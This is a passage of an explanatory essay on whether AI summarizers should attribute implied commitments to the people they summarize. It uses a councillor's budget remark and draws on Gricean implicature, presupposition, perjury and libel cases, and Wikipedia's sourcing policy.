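# Should AI systems attribute inferred commitments to the people whose views they summarize?

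## What an inferred commitment is, with a worked example

When an AI assistant summarizes a debate, a document or a user's message, it makes attributions, which are statements that a named person said, thinks, wants or accepts something. Some attributions repeat what the person said, while others report what the person implied, took for granted or would have to accept. Philosophers of language and theorists of argument discuss these additions as commitments. A commitment is a proposition that others can fairly hold a speaker to, by asking her to defend it or criticizing her if it is false. An inferred commitment is one that she did not assert but that someone else works out from her words. People often draw such inferences, mostly without trouble, but they dispute which ones a summary may attribute to the speaker.

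For example, a town councillor might say at a budget meeting, "The school roof still leaks, and last year we spent £400,000 on the pool." A summarizer might then write any of these seven sentences about her.

| No. | Sentence in the summary | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She said the roof leaks. | Assertion |
| 2 | She said more than £300,000 went to the pool. | Entailment |
| 3 | She holds that the roof leaked before. | Presupposition |
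| 4 | She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof. | Implicature |
| 5 | She assumes the council may move pool money to schools. | Unexpressed premise |
| 6 | She is committed to closing the pool. | Consequence that needs outside facts |
| 7 | She cares little about swimmers. | Imputed motive |

Sentence 1 needs no inference, and sentence 2 needs very little. Sentence 2 is an entailment, which means it must be true if the speaker's statement is true. Anyone who spent £400,000 spent more than £300,000, and checking this takes no knowledge of the councillor or the town. Sentence 2 is still a slightly bad report, because a reader who sees "more than £300,000" will assume the councillor gave no exact figure, when she did.

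A presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted. The lecture notes of the EGG School (2016), a summer school in linguistics, give the example of "John still smokes", which presupposes "John used to smoke". Likewise, "The roof still leaks" presupposes that the roof leaked before. Linguists test for presupposition by putting the sentence inside a question or a conditional. "Does the school roof still leak?" takes the earlier leaks for granted, even though it makes no claim about the roof today. Entailments don't carry over in this way, so "Did we spend £400,000 on the pool?" leaves open whether anyone spent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) adds a second difference, which matters more for summaries. When a sentence stands on its own, a speaker can disown its implicatures but not its entailments or presuppositions, which is why "The roof still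 leaks, but it never leaked before" sounds like a mistake.

The labels are not entirely settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "still" among the words that trigger a *conventional* implicature, which comes from the word's meaning. Zakkou (2025) argues that some things a sentence entails may also count as *conversational* implicatures, which depend on context. The choice of label changes little for sentence 3, because on either account the councillor cannot assert it without committing herself to the claim that there was an earlier leak.

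### How a hearer arrives at sentence 4

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The speaker could cancel it by adding "but I don't mean that". The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said the garage is open, but his answer would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so he implicates that it is open, or at least may be.

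Grice's explanation starts from the cooperative principle that people in a conversation generally contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He divided the maxims under this principle into four groups. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. The maxims of quality are not to say what you believe is false or lack good evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxims of manner are to be clear, brief and orderly. A remark can seem to break a maxim while the speaker is still cooperating. The hearer then looks for something the speaker must be thinking that would make the remark cooperative.

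Applied to the councillor, the reasoning goes like this:

1. She has stated two facts, a leaking roof and a £400,000 bill. The word "and" does not say how they connect.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. The meeting exists to decide on spending, and she is presumably contributing to that.
3. Taken at face value, the second half of her remark is irrelevant, because last year's pool bill has no bearing on whether a roof leaks. It also looks like more information than a report on the roof requires. (Grice doubted that quantity needed its "no more" clause, since relevance may already cover such cases.)
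4. Both problems disappear if she thinks that the money should have gone to the roof. The pool is then relevant, and the figure is the amount of detail that a comparison calls for.
5. She can see that her listeners are able to work this out, and she does nothing to stop them. So she implicates it.

Listeners do not go through these steps consciously. Grice required that an argument of this kind be available to replace the intuition, and he listed what goes into it: the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all of this and know that they do. A transcript gives a summarizer the words but may give very little of the rest.

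Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. The councillor's remark would be just as relevant if she meant that a council with £400,000 for a pool can afford a roof, or that the pool had its turn last year and the school should have its turn now. She could believe either and still think the pool was money well spent. When several suppositions would each preserve the presumption that a speaker is cooperating, Grice took the implicature to be the disjunction of them, which is often open-ended. His reasoning therefore supports roughly "the money should have gone to the roof, or the council can afford the roof, or it is the school's turn". Sentence 4 gives only the first of these, which is the most contentious.

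### Cancelling an implicature and denying it

The councillor can cancel sentence 4 explicitly by adding, "and I was glad we did, but now let's mend the roof." The context can also cancel it. If the chair had asked her to read out the outstanding repairs and last year's largest bills, the same words would imply no criticism. Cancellation in this sense requires only that the speaker can add the disclaimer without contradicting what she said, which is nearly always possible with an implicature.

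A disclaimer can be logically consistent and still not be believable. Macagno (2023), in *Practical (un)cancellability*, discusses a job interview in which the boss asks a woman with small children how she will manage the long hours, and she replies, "I have a mother." She could add without contradiction that her mother will not be helping, but she could not then reasonably defend her answer. Macagno calls an implication theoretically cancellable if the speaker can deny it without contradiction, and practically cancellable only if she could justify the denial against criticism.

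A denial usually comes after somebody has objected. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, observes that a full denial has two parts. The speaker withdraws the suggestion ("I didn't mean that") and offers another reading ("I only meant this"). The second part has to describe a context in which the words would naturally have carried the other reading, and the more easily hearers can think of that context, the more plausible the denial is. If a colleague accuses the councillor of wanting to take the pool's money, the councillor could plausibly reply, "I only meant that we can find large sums when we want to." The councillor could also say, "I was only listing buildings," but nobody at the meeting would believe it.

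Some philosophers treat deniability as a question about evidence. In *On Deniability*, Dinges and Zakkou (2023) propose that a speaker has deniability if she can make it irrational for her audience to reason in certain ways. In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) compares the hearer's position to holding a lottery ticket, since the hearer can be justifiably very confident that the speaker intended the message and still not be in a position to know it. This describes sentence 4 fairly well, because a summarizer could be right to consider it very likely and still lack the grounds to write "she thinks" without qualification.

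Cancelling an implicature is puzzling because if the councillor meant the criticism, no later clause can change that, and if she didn't, there was nothing to cancel. Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, accept this point and conclude that speakers deny implicatures rather than retract them. Macagno replies that the puzzle arises only if we identify the implicature with the speaker's act of intending, and that she can cancel it if it is what hearers can properly derive from her words in context. The disagreement also applies to summaries, because a summarizer has no access to the intention and only partial access to the context.

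### Premises, outside facts and motives

An unexpressed premise is a claim that an argument needs but the arguer left out. If sentence 4 is right, the councillor was arguing that the money went to the wrong place, because the roof leaks and the money went to the pool. Nobody can fault a council for not moving money it had no power to move, so this argument needs something like sentence 5. But sentence 5 depends on sentence 4. If she meant that it is now the school's turn, she never made this argument, so there is no missing premise to attribute to her.

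Even granting the argument, several premises would fit the gap. Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, describes the method of pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory. Its analysts begin with the "logical minimum", a bare conditional from the stated premises to the conclusion. For the councillor this would be "if the roof still leaks and we spent £400,000 on the pool, then the money should have gone to the roof", which makes the argument valid and tells nobody anything. They then look for a "pragmatic optimum" in five steps:

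1. Identify the argument.
2. Judge how well defined the context is.
3. List the premises that would make the argument valid.
4. Keep those that belong to the speaker's commitments in that context.
5. Choose the most informative of what remains.

Oswald objects that the fourth step contains the whole difficulty and that the method doesn't specify how to carry it out. His example is a Swiss tabloid story that mocked the actor Ashton Kutcher for giving marriage advice in a magazine while his wife was filing for divorce. Oswald lists eleven candidates for the missing premise. The journalist's argument is valid if the premise is "if his marriage is not successful, he is a poor counsellor", but it commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent if the premise is "if his marriage is successful, he is a credible counsellor". The analyst's choice of premise therefore determines whether the journalist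 reasoned badly. Oswald would choose the candidate that gives the most contextual effect for the least mental effort, though he grants that the result still depends on the analyst's own hypotheses about meaning.

Other premises would also fill the gap in the councillor's argument, such as "£400,000 would have paid for the roof", "a dry school matters more than a pool", or "schools should always come before leisure". The philosopher Trudy Govier warns in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that it may be unfair to commit an arguer to sweeping generalizations like the last one, which are much easier to attack than the inference the arguer made. A summary that adds one is partway to a straw man, a misrepresentation of someone's position that makes it easier to refute.

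Another problem with sentence 5 is the verb "assumes." Robert Ennis's 1982 classification of implicit assumptions, which *The Problem of Missing Premisses* recounts, includes unstated premises that the argument needs and ones that the arguer implicitly used. "She assumes" means that she used the premise, but the reasoning behind sentence 5 shows only that her argument needs it. She may never have wondered whether the pool money came with conditions.

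Sentence 6 depends on facts that the councillor did not mention. Suppose the accounts show no way to pay for the roof except closing the pool. Anyone who puts the roof first this year then has a reason to close the pool. But she may not know the accounts, and on reading them she might decide to live with the leak. The facts establish that she faces a choice, but sentence 6 presents the choice as already made. Sentence 7 has even less support. Her remark makes sense without it, no argument of hers needs it, and a councillor who swims every morning could have said the same thing.

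### Commitment, belief and the missing original

The seven sentences use verbs that describe different things. "She said" describes her words, "she thinks" describes what she believes, and "she is committed to" describes her public position, which can differ from both her words and her beliefs.

Charles Hamblin, who brought the notion of commitment into the formal study of dialogue, distinguished it from belief: "We do not believe everything we say; but our saying it commits us". De Brabanter and Dendale quote the remark in *Commitment*, where they survey how linguists use the term. If the councillor knows that builders mended the roof yesterday, she does not believe that it leaks, but her colleagues can still hold her to her claim that it does. She may also think the pool is hideous, but nobody can hold her to that, because she has given no sign of it. Hamblin proposed that each speaker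 has a "commitment store", a running record of what she has put forward, and Douglas Walton later added a "dark side" for commitments that are only partly visible. De Brabanter and Dendale note that researchers still disagree about whether an assertion commits a speaker to its presuppositions and implicatures as well as its content.

In face-to-face talk, a wrong attribution tends not to last. Morency and colleagues give the example of Laszlo, who remarks that the garbage can is full again. Lucinda takes this as a request and says she is too busy to take it out. Laszlo answers that he was just pointing out that it's full. Either Lucinda misread him or he backed down, but his reply made clear that he rejected the attribution. A summary reaches people who were not at the meeting, usually with no councillor present to object. Often they cannot see the original either, so they have only the summary's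 wording to go on.

Morency and colleagues argue that reporting verbs carry much of the information about whether a commitment was stated or inferred. "Laszlo said he would come" is a fair report of "I'll come", of "You can count on me", and of "Yes" when he was asked whether he would come. A reporter who writes "Laszlo implied that he would come" warns readers that some interpretation was involved. Writing "she said" for something she only implied removes that warning. "She thinks" is arguably worse than it appears, because readers can't tell whether it reports a plain assertion or a guess about her view.

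A language model writes a summary one word or word-piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source text, the instructions and the summary so far, and the system selects one. The same process produces sentence 1 and sentence 4, and it does not by itself record whether the words rest on an assertion, an implicature or a guess. But developers can ask for such a record in the instructions, train the model to provide one, or add a separate check.

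### The question and the competing views

The question is which of the seven sentences a summary may report as "she said" or "she thinks", which it may include only as a labelled inference, and which it should leave out. A labelled inference is an implication that the summarizer states and marks as its own. For sentence 4, it might read, "The comparison suggests that the pool money could have gone to the roof, though she did not say so."

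People who have thought about this give at least six answers:

- A summary should attribute only what the speaker said.
- It should attribute what she meant, including what she implied and expected her listeners to catch.
- Speakers answer for what their claims imply and assume, whether or not they had it in mind, so a summary may attribute that too.
- A summary should give a steelman, a stronger version of her argument than the one she gave.
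- It should state her view so that people who share it would take the writer for one of them, a standard known as the ideological Turing test.
- It should keep her name on what she said and state any implication separately, as a labelled inference.

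## The view that a summary should attribute only what was said

Holders of the strict view would accept sentence 1, "She said the roof leaks", but would attribute nearly nothing else to the councillor. They can agree that people at the meeting took her to be complaining about the pool, and even that those people understood her correctly. But the listeners partly inferred the complaint, so holders of this view think a summary shouldn't report it as though she had stated all of it herself.

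The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defends this thought in detail in *Stating and Insinuating* (2012). Her subject is testimony, or how we come to know things by being told them. When a speaker states something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, under a norm that she should state only what she knows. This gives the hearer a reason to take her word for it. To work out an implicature, the hearer also needs what Fricker calls knowledge context, his picture of what both of them know, what they have already said and what the conversation is for. He may have that picture wrong. The speaker may have misjudged what he would infer, or never quite worked out what she was suggesting. And because the speaker's intention is private, she can always deny it, sometimes in bad faith, and nobody can refute her. In a passage quoted in Peet's *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* (2015),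 Fricker writes that a speaker can be "nailed" for a statement but "never as having insinuated" something.

Fricker adds an argument about blame, which García-Carpintero discusses in *Sneaky Assertions*. If I tell you one thing and you infer another, the inference is up to you, and you take on at least half the responsibility for the resulting belief. Fricker is concerned with hearers, so the argument has to be extended to cover summaries. A summarizer who writes "She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof" has made the inference for the reader. The reader sees only the conclusion, attributed to the councillor, and will treat her as having vouched for all of it.

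García-Carpintero objects that hearers also need inference to recover what a speaker *says*, and that people deny what they said as well as what they implied. Fricker herself mentions Senator Jon Kyl, who claimed that abortion was well over 90 per cent of what Planned Parenthood does. When the claim turned out to be false, his defence was that it "was not intended to be a factual statement". Peet imagines a party host who hides the good lagers outside and tells a guest that "every beer is in the fridge". When someone finds the lagers, the host says he meant every beer a vegan could drink. García-Carpintero argues that if the need for inference splits responsibility for implicatures between speaker and hearer, it also splits responsibility for most of what we say.

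This seems right, so "undeniable" is too strong a word for what a speaker commits herself to by stating something. But a rule for summaries needs only a difference of degree. García-Carpintero agrees that implied claims are easier to deny than explicit ones, and Peet notes that the excuses sound less plausible as his examples move from implicature towards plain statement. Kyl's excuse is absurd, but the councillor could say "I only meant that we can find large sums when we want to" without sounding absurd.

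### Rules in court, in journalism and on Wikipedia

In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath in his company's bankruptcy proceedings. A lawyer for a creditor asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn cheques on it for more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, and in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

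Writing for the court, Chief Justice Burger conceded that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably take the answer to imply that there had never been a personal account. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who "states" what he does not believe, and the court declined to extend it to what a witness implies. Earnest witnesses under pressure often give answers that miss the question, and Burger did not want them to fear a jury's guesses about what they had meant to suggest. It would have been much simpler for the lawyer to clear up the answer by asking one more question.

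The case shows an advantage of literal reports, though a rule about criminal punishment doesn't settle how to write a summary. "Bronston denied ever having had a Swiss account" turns his implicature into a statement and removes the oddity that should have prompted the next question. A reader can still notice that oddity in "When the lawyer asked about his own past accounts, Bronston mentioned one of the company's."

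Journalists face a version of this rule when they use quotation marks. Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson contained long quotations that did not match her tapes, and he sued for libel. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat every altered quotation as false, since reporters have to tidy up speech. It asked whether the alteration made "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Masson said on tape that he "just liked" the name he had adopted, and the court found Malcolm's version, "it sounded better", close enough. He also said that senior colleagues thought him "much too junior" to be seen with. Malcolm quoted him as saying he was "like an intellectual gigolo", and the court held that a jury could find this materially different.

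A lower court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. The Supreme Court rejected this standard because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are reading the speaker's own statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. The rule therefore protects both the speaker's reputation and the usefulness of quotation marks to everyone else.

The ruling supports the strict view less than it may seem to, though. The court left writers room to interpret ambiguous sources in their own words, and a claim about what "she thinks" isn't in quotation marks. A strict summarizer who extends the rule to sentence 4 has to argue that readers take "she said that" or "she thinks that" almost as literally as a quotation. That is believable for "said" in meeting minutes, but less so for "thinks". The legal threshold is also far more lenient than any a careful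 summarizer would adopt. Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* records that a jury eventually found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required.

Wikipedia's no original research policy is the closest match to the strict view. It bars editors from combining several sources, or separate passages of one source, to state or imply a conclusion that no source states explicitly. In the policy's example, one sentence says that the United Nations' stated aim is to maintain peace, *but* there have been 160 wars since its creation. Another says that this is its aim, *and* there have been *only* 160 wars since then. Both sentences report the same facts but imply opposite verdicts, which the editor has added. The rule helps readers check an article, because each statement in it should be one that some source makes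 explicitly.

The councillor put the leaking roof and the pool bill side by side herself. That distinguishes Sentence 4 from a textbook violation, though it looks like one because it adds a "therefore". An editor who reports her remark in full passes on a suggestion already in it, rather than creating one by joining remarks from separate parts of a speech. The policy allows for this, since editors must preserve a source's "meaning or implication" when they rephrase it, and to do that they have to notice what it implies.

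### The argument from scale

Human minute-takers make different errors. Some read criticism into every contrast a speaker draws, while others miss criticism that was intended. An AI assistant that serves thousands of councils tends to make much the same errors in all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it reads remarks like the councillor's as complaints, and that one speaker in ten meant something else. Over a million such remarks, it would produce 100,000 wrong attributions, all of them overstating criticism. Anyone who used the summaries to find out what councillors think about leisure spending would find more hostility than the councillors felt.

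People are mostly absent when someone reads a summary of their views, so they can't object as Laszlo did. The assistant is also badly placed to judge what they implied. Mazzarella, drawing on Lee and Pinker's work on indirect speech, observes that third parties to a conversation lack the tone of voice, facial expressions and shared assumptions that help someone infer what a speaker was hinting at. An assistant working from a transcript is a third party in this sense, and so is whoever reads its summary.

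But a habit of summarizing literally spreads just as widely. If an assistant always drops implied criticism, thousands of councillors who did mean to complain will appear to have merely listed facts. Scale makes any systematic error worse, so it gives no reason to prefer one error to the other. The strict view therefore also needs the premise that leaving an implicature unstated does less damage than inventing one. One decent reason to believe this is that a reader who has the councillor's two facts can still draw the inference, whereas a reader who has only sentence 4 can't recover what she said. But this holds only if the summary keeps both facts, and a short summary may leave one out.

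### Omission, irony and paraphrase

The summary "She said the roof leaks" contains nothing false, but it omits what she was saying about the pool. Malcolm's cut to Masson's account had a similar effect. In her version, a colleague asks Masson to keep silent because it is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, the colleague also says that silence would save face and might get Masson his job back. Without those words, Masson seems to be refusing to act honourably, when he was also turning down a reward for keeping quiet. The Supreme Court thought a jury could find the difference defamatory.

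In a footnote to his *Bronston* opinion, Burger notes that fraud law is harsher than perjury law on people who create false impressions with true statements, because a fraudster generally "selects and arranges" the statements himself, whereas counsel largely controls what a witness discloses. A summarizer also selects and arranges statements, so the footnote poses a problem for anyone who defends a summary on the ground that each sentence in it is true.

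Defenders of the strict view reply that a summary can fix a misleading omission by including more of the source. "She said the school roof still leaks and that the council spent £400,000 on the pool last year" is not much longer than sentence 4, and it keeps the comparison without interpreting it. This works well for a single remark, but someone cutting a three-hour meeting to a page has to decide which facts belong together, and can't do that without some idea of what point each speaker was making.

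Irony raises a different problem for the strict view. In García-Carpintero's example, a speaker sarcastically says "Paul is a good friend" to convey that Paul is disloyal. Reporting that "she said that Paul is a good friend" repeats her words but reverses her view. A defender can answer that the strict view covers only assertions, and that she uttered the sentence without asserting it. The summarizer should then quote her and mention the sarcasm. That seems right, but recognizing sarcasm takes the same kind of inference as recognizing an implicature, and a transcript doesn't record her tone of voice. The strict view limits what a summarizer may attribute to speakers, but the summarizer still has to interpret what they mean.

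Paraphrase raises the same difficulty in nearly every sentence. In *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, Hall and Mazzarella (2023) distinguish two ways context fills out what someone says. "This glue isn't strong enough" needs *completion*, because it is neither true nor false until we know what the glue is for. "I'm going to the cinema", in reply to a dinner invitation, is already a full claim, but hearers *expand* it by adding "this evening". In their experiments, people held speakers more accountable for explicit falsehoods than for implied ones.

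A strict summarizer could draw the line at completing a sentence where its words require it. She would change the councillor's "we" to "the council" but otherwise keep the speaker's wording. If someone says that Amanda and Beau "got married and had children", she would not write that they married first. The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses this example to argue that a speaker who knows the children came first misleads without lying. Hall and Mazzarella share her intuition about the case but doubt that the line generally separates lying from misleading, because studies of what people call a lie do not support it. It may still be useful as a drafting rule, since a summarizer can use it to decide when to leave the wording alone.

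Ordinary reporters are much looser than this. When William F. Buckley ran for mayor of New York in 1965, someone asked what he would do if he won, and he answered, "Demand a recount." García-Carpintero quotes a later article by Wills, which recounts the joke and adds that Buckley "never again said he could not win". Buckley had never strictly said so, but few readers would object to the paraphrase. A defender of the strict view can reply that Wills printed the joke first, so his readers could judge the paraphrase for themselves, which readers of a summary often can't do.

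### The seven sentences under the strict view

Sentence 1 passes if the verb is "said" and not "thinks", since people do not always believe what they say. Sentences 4 to 7 fail because the councillor did not state the complaint about the pool, the premise about moving money, the plan to close the pool or the indifference to swimmers. Sentences 2 and 3 are harder to judge, and people who agree on everything so far can disagree about them.

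If "what was said" means her exact claims, the view rules out sentence 2, along with a harmless paraphrase such as "she said the roof isn't watertight". If it includes everything those claims entail, the view allows far too much, since her remark entails that the council spent more than £1 on the pool, and that either the roof leaks or the mayor is a spy. Buchanan and Schiller observe that we can't reasonably be held accountable for everything that follows from what we say.

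Wikipedia's policy suggests a middle course. It permits routine calculations if editors agree that the result is correct and a "meaningful reflection of the sources". Under this policy, if the councillor had mentioned £250,000 in spring and £150,000 in autumn, a summarizer could report £400,000. Sentence 2 is correct but reflects the source poorly, because it is less precise than the figure she gave.

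The content of sentence 3 is secure, but "She holds that the roof leaked before" presents a passing mention as a point she was making. The risk of misrepresenting her is greater when the presupposition comes from somebody else. Suppose a resident asks, "When did the council stop caring about the school?" and she replies, "The budget changed in March." She hasn't challenged the assumption that the council stopped caring, but it would be unfair to write that she accepts it. A strict summarizer might therefore attribute presuppositions that come from the speaker's own wording, but not those that come from someone else's question.

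It is simpler to write "She said the roof still leaks", since "still" implies that the roof leaked before. The assistant then doesn't need sentence 3 until a user asks whether the councillor said that the roof had leaked before.

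## The view that a summary should attribute what the speaker meant

Under the strict view, a summary omits the councillor's complaint about the pool even if everyone at the meeting understood it and she would be annoyed to find it missing. Critics think this gets faithfulness wrong. In their view, a summary exists to tell absent people what those present learned, so if the councillor conveyed a complaint, it belongs in the summary under her name.

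Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, give the fullest argument for this view. They work within Relevance Theory, on which a remark is more relevant the more it changes what a hearer can conclude and the less effort it takes to process. Hearers expect speakers to offer them something relevant, but have no special reason to expect it in words, provided they can recognize that the speaker meant it. If someone asks you about a wine and you taste it, raise your eyebrows and make a satisfied noise, you have committed yourself to the claim that the wine is good without saying anything. Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that speakers are committed to whatever makes their behaviour relevant to the audience.

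Suppose a woman tells a man "It's 7.30" when both know he has to catch a train at 7.32. She is committed to the time being exactly 7.30. If she didn't know about the train, the same words would commit her only to the time being about 7.30, and it might already be later than 7.32. "She said it was 7.30" is an accurate literal report in both cases, but only in the first could he fairly blame her if he missed the train. As Buchanan and Schiller put it, we are sometimes responsible for more than the literal content of our words and sometimes, as in the second case, for less.

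Neither example quite covers sentence 4, though. In the train case, context settles how precisely to take the speaker's words, which a strict summarizer might allow. The wine taster said nothing, so there is no literal message for the implied one to compete with. The councillor stated two facts and also hinted at a complaint. Emanuel Viebahn, whose account Elder sets out in *Pragmatic Inference* (2024), thinks this difference matters. A gardener who says "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" is committed to having had a good crop, because the implied message replaces the literal one. But suppose A says that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and B replies that Smith has been visiting New York a lot. B has added a suggestion to a statement that makes sense without it, and Viebahn thinks B can consistently decline to defend the suggestion. The councillor's complaint is like B's suggestion,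 so on Viebahn's account she isn't committed to it.

Bonalumi and colleagues would answer that what counts is the common ground, the information that speaker and hearer both treat as shared, however it got there. They cite their own experiments on broken promises in support. They regard perjury trials and marriage vows as special cases, in which an institution has decided that the exact words count. That seems a good reply to anyone who would model all summaries on *Bronston*, though official minutes may be a special case too.

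### Lying by implication

Meibauer's *On commitment to untruthful implicatures* (2023) goes further and argues that a speaker who deliberately implies something false has lied. Saul would call this misleading, but Meibauer replies that misleading someone with words is the same thing as conveying an untruthful implicature. Implicatures can be true or false, and he agrees with Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, the founders of Relevance Theory, that speakers are as responsible for them as for what they state. He favours Viebahn's definition of lying, which doesn't require the liar to put the content of the lie into words. On this definition, A lies to B if A performs a communicative act with some content, intends to communicate that content to B, commits herself to it and believes it false.

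The definition can't establish that speakers are committed to their implicatures, because commitment is one of its conditions. To show that they are committed, Meibauer relies mostly on experiments in which ordinary people call false implicatures lies. But Viebahn, according to Elder, would not count B's remark about New York as a lie even if B knew that Smith was single.

Still, the argument shows that a literal summary can hide a deception. Suppose the £400,000 was a grant that the council could spend only on the pool, and the councillor knew this. Both of her statements would still be true. If she wanted her listeners to think the council could have spent the money on the roof, she deceived them, and on Meibauer's account she lied. A fact-checker who reads only "She said the roof still leaks and the council spent £400,000 on the pool" will find both statements true and look no further.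 If he reads "She suggested that the pool money could have gone to the roof", he can check whether the council was allowed to spend it there.

### What a literal report loses

People leave out what they expect their hearers to know or work out. Elder imagines a diner who calls a waiter over and says she is quite cold under the air conditioning. Her main message is a request to turn it off, and it would be very odd for her to add that she was enjoying the cold. A manager who reads that "a customer mentioned being cold" would not learn that she wanted the air conditioning turned off.

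Other speakers are indirect on purpose. In an example that Elder takes from Mazzarella, a driver asks a police officer whether there might be "some way we could take care of the ticket here". When the officer mentions arrest, the driver says he was only wondering about paying by mobile terminal. A summarizer with room for only one short sentence can write either that the driver offered a bribe or that he asked about paying on the spot. The second version repeats the driver's cover story, even though it looks more cautious. Quoting him would avoid the choice, but a summary can't quote everything.

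Threats and coded appeals raise the same problem. If a man tells a shopkeeper that the street has had a lot of fires lately, a strictly literal summary would report the remark but omit the threat. It would also omit what a politician's coded phrase means to his followers, who are the only people who recognize it. Steven Pinker and colleagues argue, in work that Elder discusses, that people make bribes and threats indirectly because even a slim chance of being able to deny them is valuable. If summaries never reported insinuations, such speakers could also count on the record to omit what they meant.

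### The summarizer as an overhearer

The main difficulty for this view is that the speaker was usually not talking to the summarizer. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on dialogue models, draws on psychological work about overhearers, people who listen to a conversation without taking part. The participants design their talk to fit their own common ground, and overhearers can only conjecture about what they mean. The paper cites a study by Eshghi and Healey in which overhearers understood less than side participants, people whom the speakers recognize as part of the conversation but aren't addressing at that moment. Side participants understood nearly as well as the addressees.

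An assistant that summarizes a transcript may have every word and still be an overhearer. If the transcript never mentions the 7.32 train, the assistant cannot tell what the speaker committed to by saying "It's 7.30." It can guess from what people in such conversations usually mean, but that is a circumstantial inference, a plausible statement based on indirect clues and not on anything said. Meibauer admits that even the intended hearer can never be sure of having derived exactly the implicature the speaker had in mind.

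Inferring what a speaker meant is even harder when the speech is coded. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) mention research on conversational partners who try to conceal from overhearers what they are referring to. When they succeed, the summarizer is one of the overhearers who cannot tell. So although literal summaries of coded appeals look naive, an outsider's guess about what the speaker meant is also least reliable in these cases. A model that has learned to recognize coded phrases will sometimes attribute a coded meaning to people who did not intend one.

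It is also unclear whose understanding "what she meant" refers to. Haro Marchal (2024), in *Joint Meaning of Speech Acts of Arguing*, distinguishes the speaker's meaning, which is what the speaker intended to communicate, from the joint meaning, which speaker and hearer construct together. On her account, the joint meaning determines what was communicated, and so what rights and obligations each of them acquires. In her example, a scene from *When Harry Met Sally*, Jess concludes that Sally must be unattractive because Harry said she has a good personality. Harry doesn't see the argument until Jess spells out the missing step, and then he rejects it. He says "a good personality" would have meant that Sally wasn't attractive if Jess had asked what she looked like, but he only happened to mention it. Someone who knew only Harry's remark might easily have made Jess's mistake.

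In *Commitment Attributions in Argumentative Exchanges*, a later paper in *Informal Logic*, Haro Marchal (2025) uses the straw man as a case study to argue that the gap between what a speaker means and how the other person interprets it affects how we should evaluate arguments in which people attribute commitments to each other. The gap matters for summaries too. Suppose a colleague asks the councillor, "So you'd have cancelled the pool?" and she answers, "I'd have done the roof first." They have settled on something close to sentence 4, and a summarizer can report it with some confidence. If the chair moves on to the next item without that exchange, a summarizer who writes "she meant" is only guessing at her intention.

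### When the context can be recovered

Defenders of the view reply that the record often contains evidence of common ground. Elder discusses a conversation in which Chad, holding his small son's hand, asks Debbie whether she will be free from 1.30 to 2.30. She says she thinks so and asks, "You want me to watch him?" Chad says yes. He could have asked his first question for many reasons, but a summarizer who also has Debbie's reply and his answer can safely write that he asked her to babysit.

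Replies also help when a speaker disputes what he implied. Elder (2021), in *Microaggression or misunderstanding?*, analyses a scene from the film *Knocked Up* in which a television executive tells a pregnant employee, Alison, that her new on-camera job comes with gym membership. She asks whether he wants her to lose weight. He laughs and denies it, but his assistant adds that they can't legally ask her to do that. A few lines later the assistant tells Alison to weigh herself, subtract about twenty and "then weigh that much". Elder argues that the more strongly hearers can infer an implicature, the less legitimately a speaker can deny it, and here each new line strengthens the inference. A summary that stopped at the executive's denial would be literally correct but misleading.

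A reply shows how a listener understood a remark, but he may have misunderstood it. In a phone call Elder reproduces, an optician tells a patient that he tried to ring her and got no reply. She says, "Oh dear," and he answers, "It's all right," as if she had apologized. She hadn't, so a summary based on his reply would wrongly attribute an apology to her. Picazo's *Distorted Debates* describes a more serious version, which she calls retroactive distortion: one speaker's later remark distorts the meaning of what another has said. She argues that such distortions can be hard to challenge and can silence people with little power. A reply is therefore good evidence of what the first speaker meant only if that speaker accepts it and was free to object. Silence is weaker evidence still, and many transcripts don't record it. In another of Elder's examples, a visitor tells an Australian woman that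 he might settle in her country, and a 0.7-second pause is enough to make him change direction.

A summarizer can recover the meaning fairly well when the record includes the question a remark answered, the facts both sides relied on and some confirmation from the speaker. It also helps if the speaker had outsiders in mind. A councillor at a public meeting expects strangers to read what she says, so she has reason to make herself clear to them, whereas two old friends exchanging messages do not. When an assistant restates a user's own request, the user is addressing it directly rather than being overheard, so it can ask what the user meant.

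### Why the view stops before sentences 6 and 7

People who hold this view accept sentence 1. They also accept sentence 4, since the complaint explains why the councillor brought up the pool, but they have to be careful with the wording. She may have meant only that the council can afford a roof, or that it is the school's turn. Meibauer recommends paraphrasing an implicature in the most neutral form that makes sense in the context. The councillor wants the council to pay for the roof on all three readings, so a summary can safely say "She pressed the council to mend the roof, contrasting it with the money spent on the pool." The exact wording of sentence 4 needs further support, such as her answer to a colleague's question.

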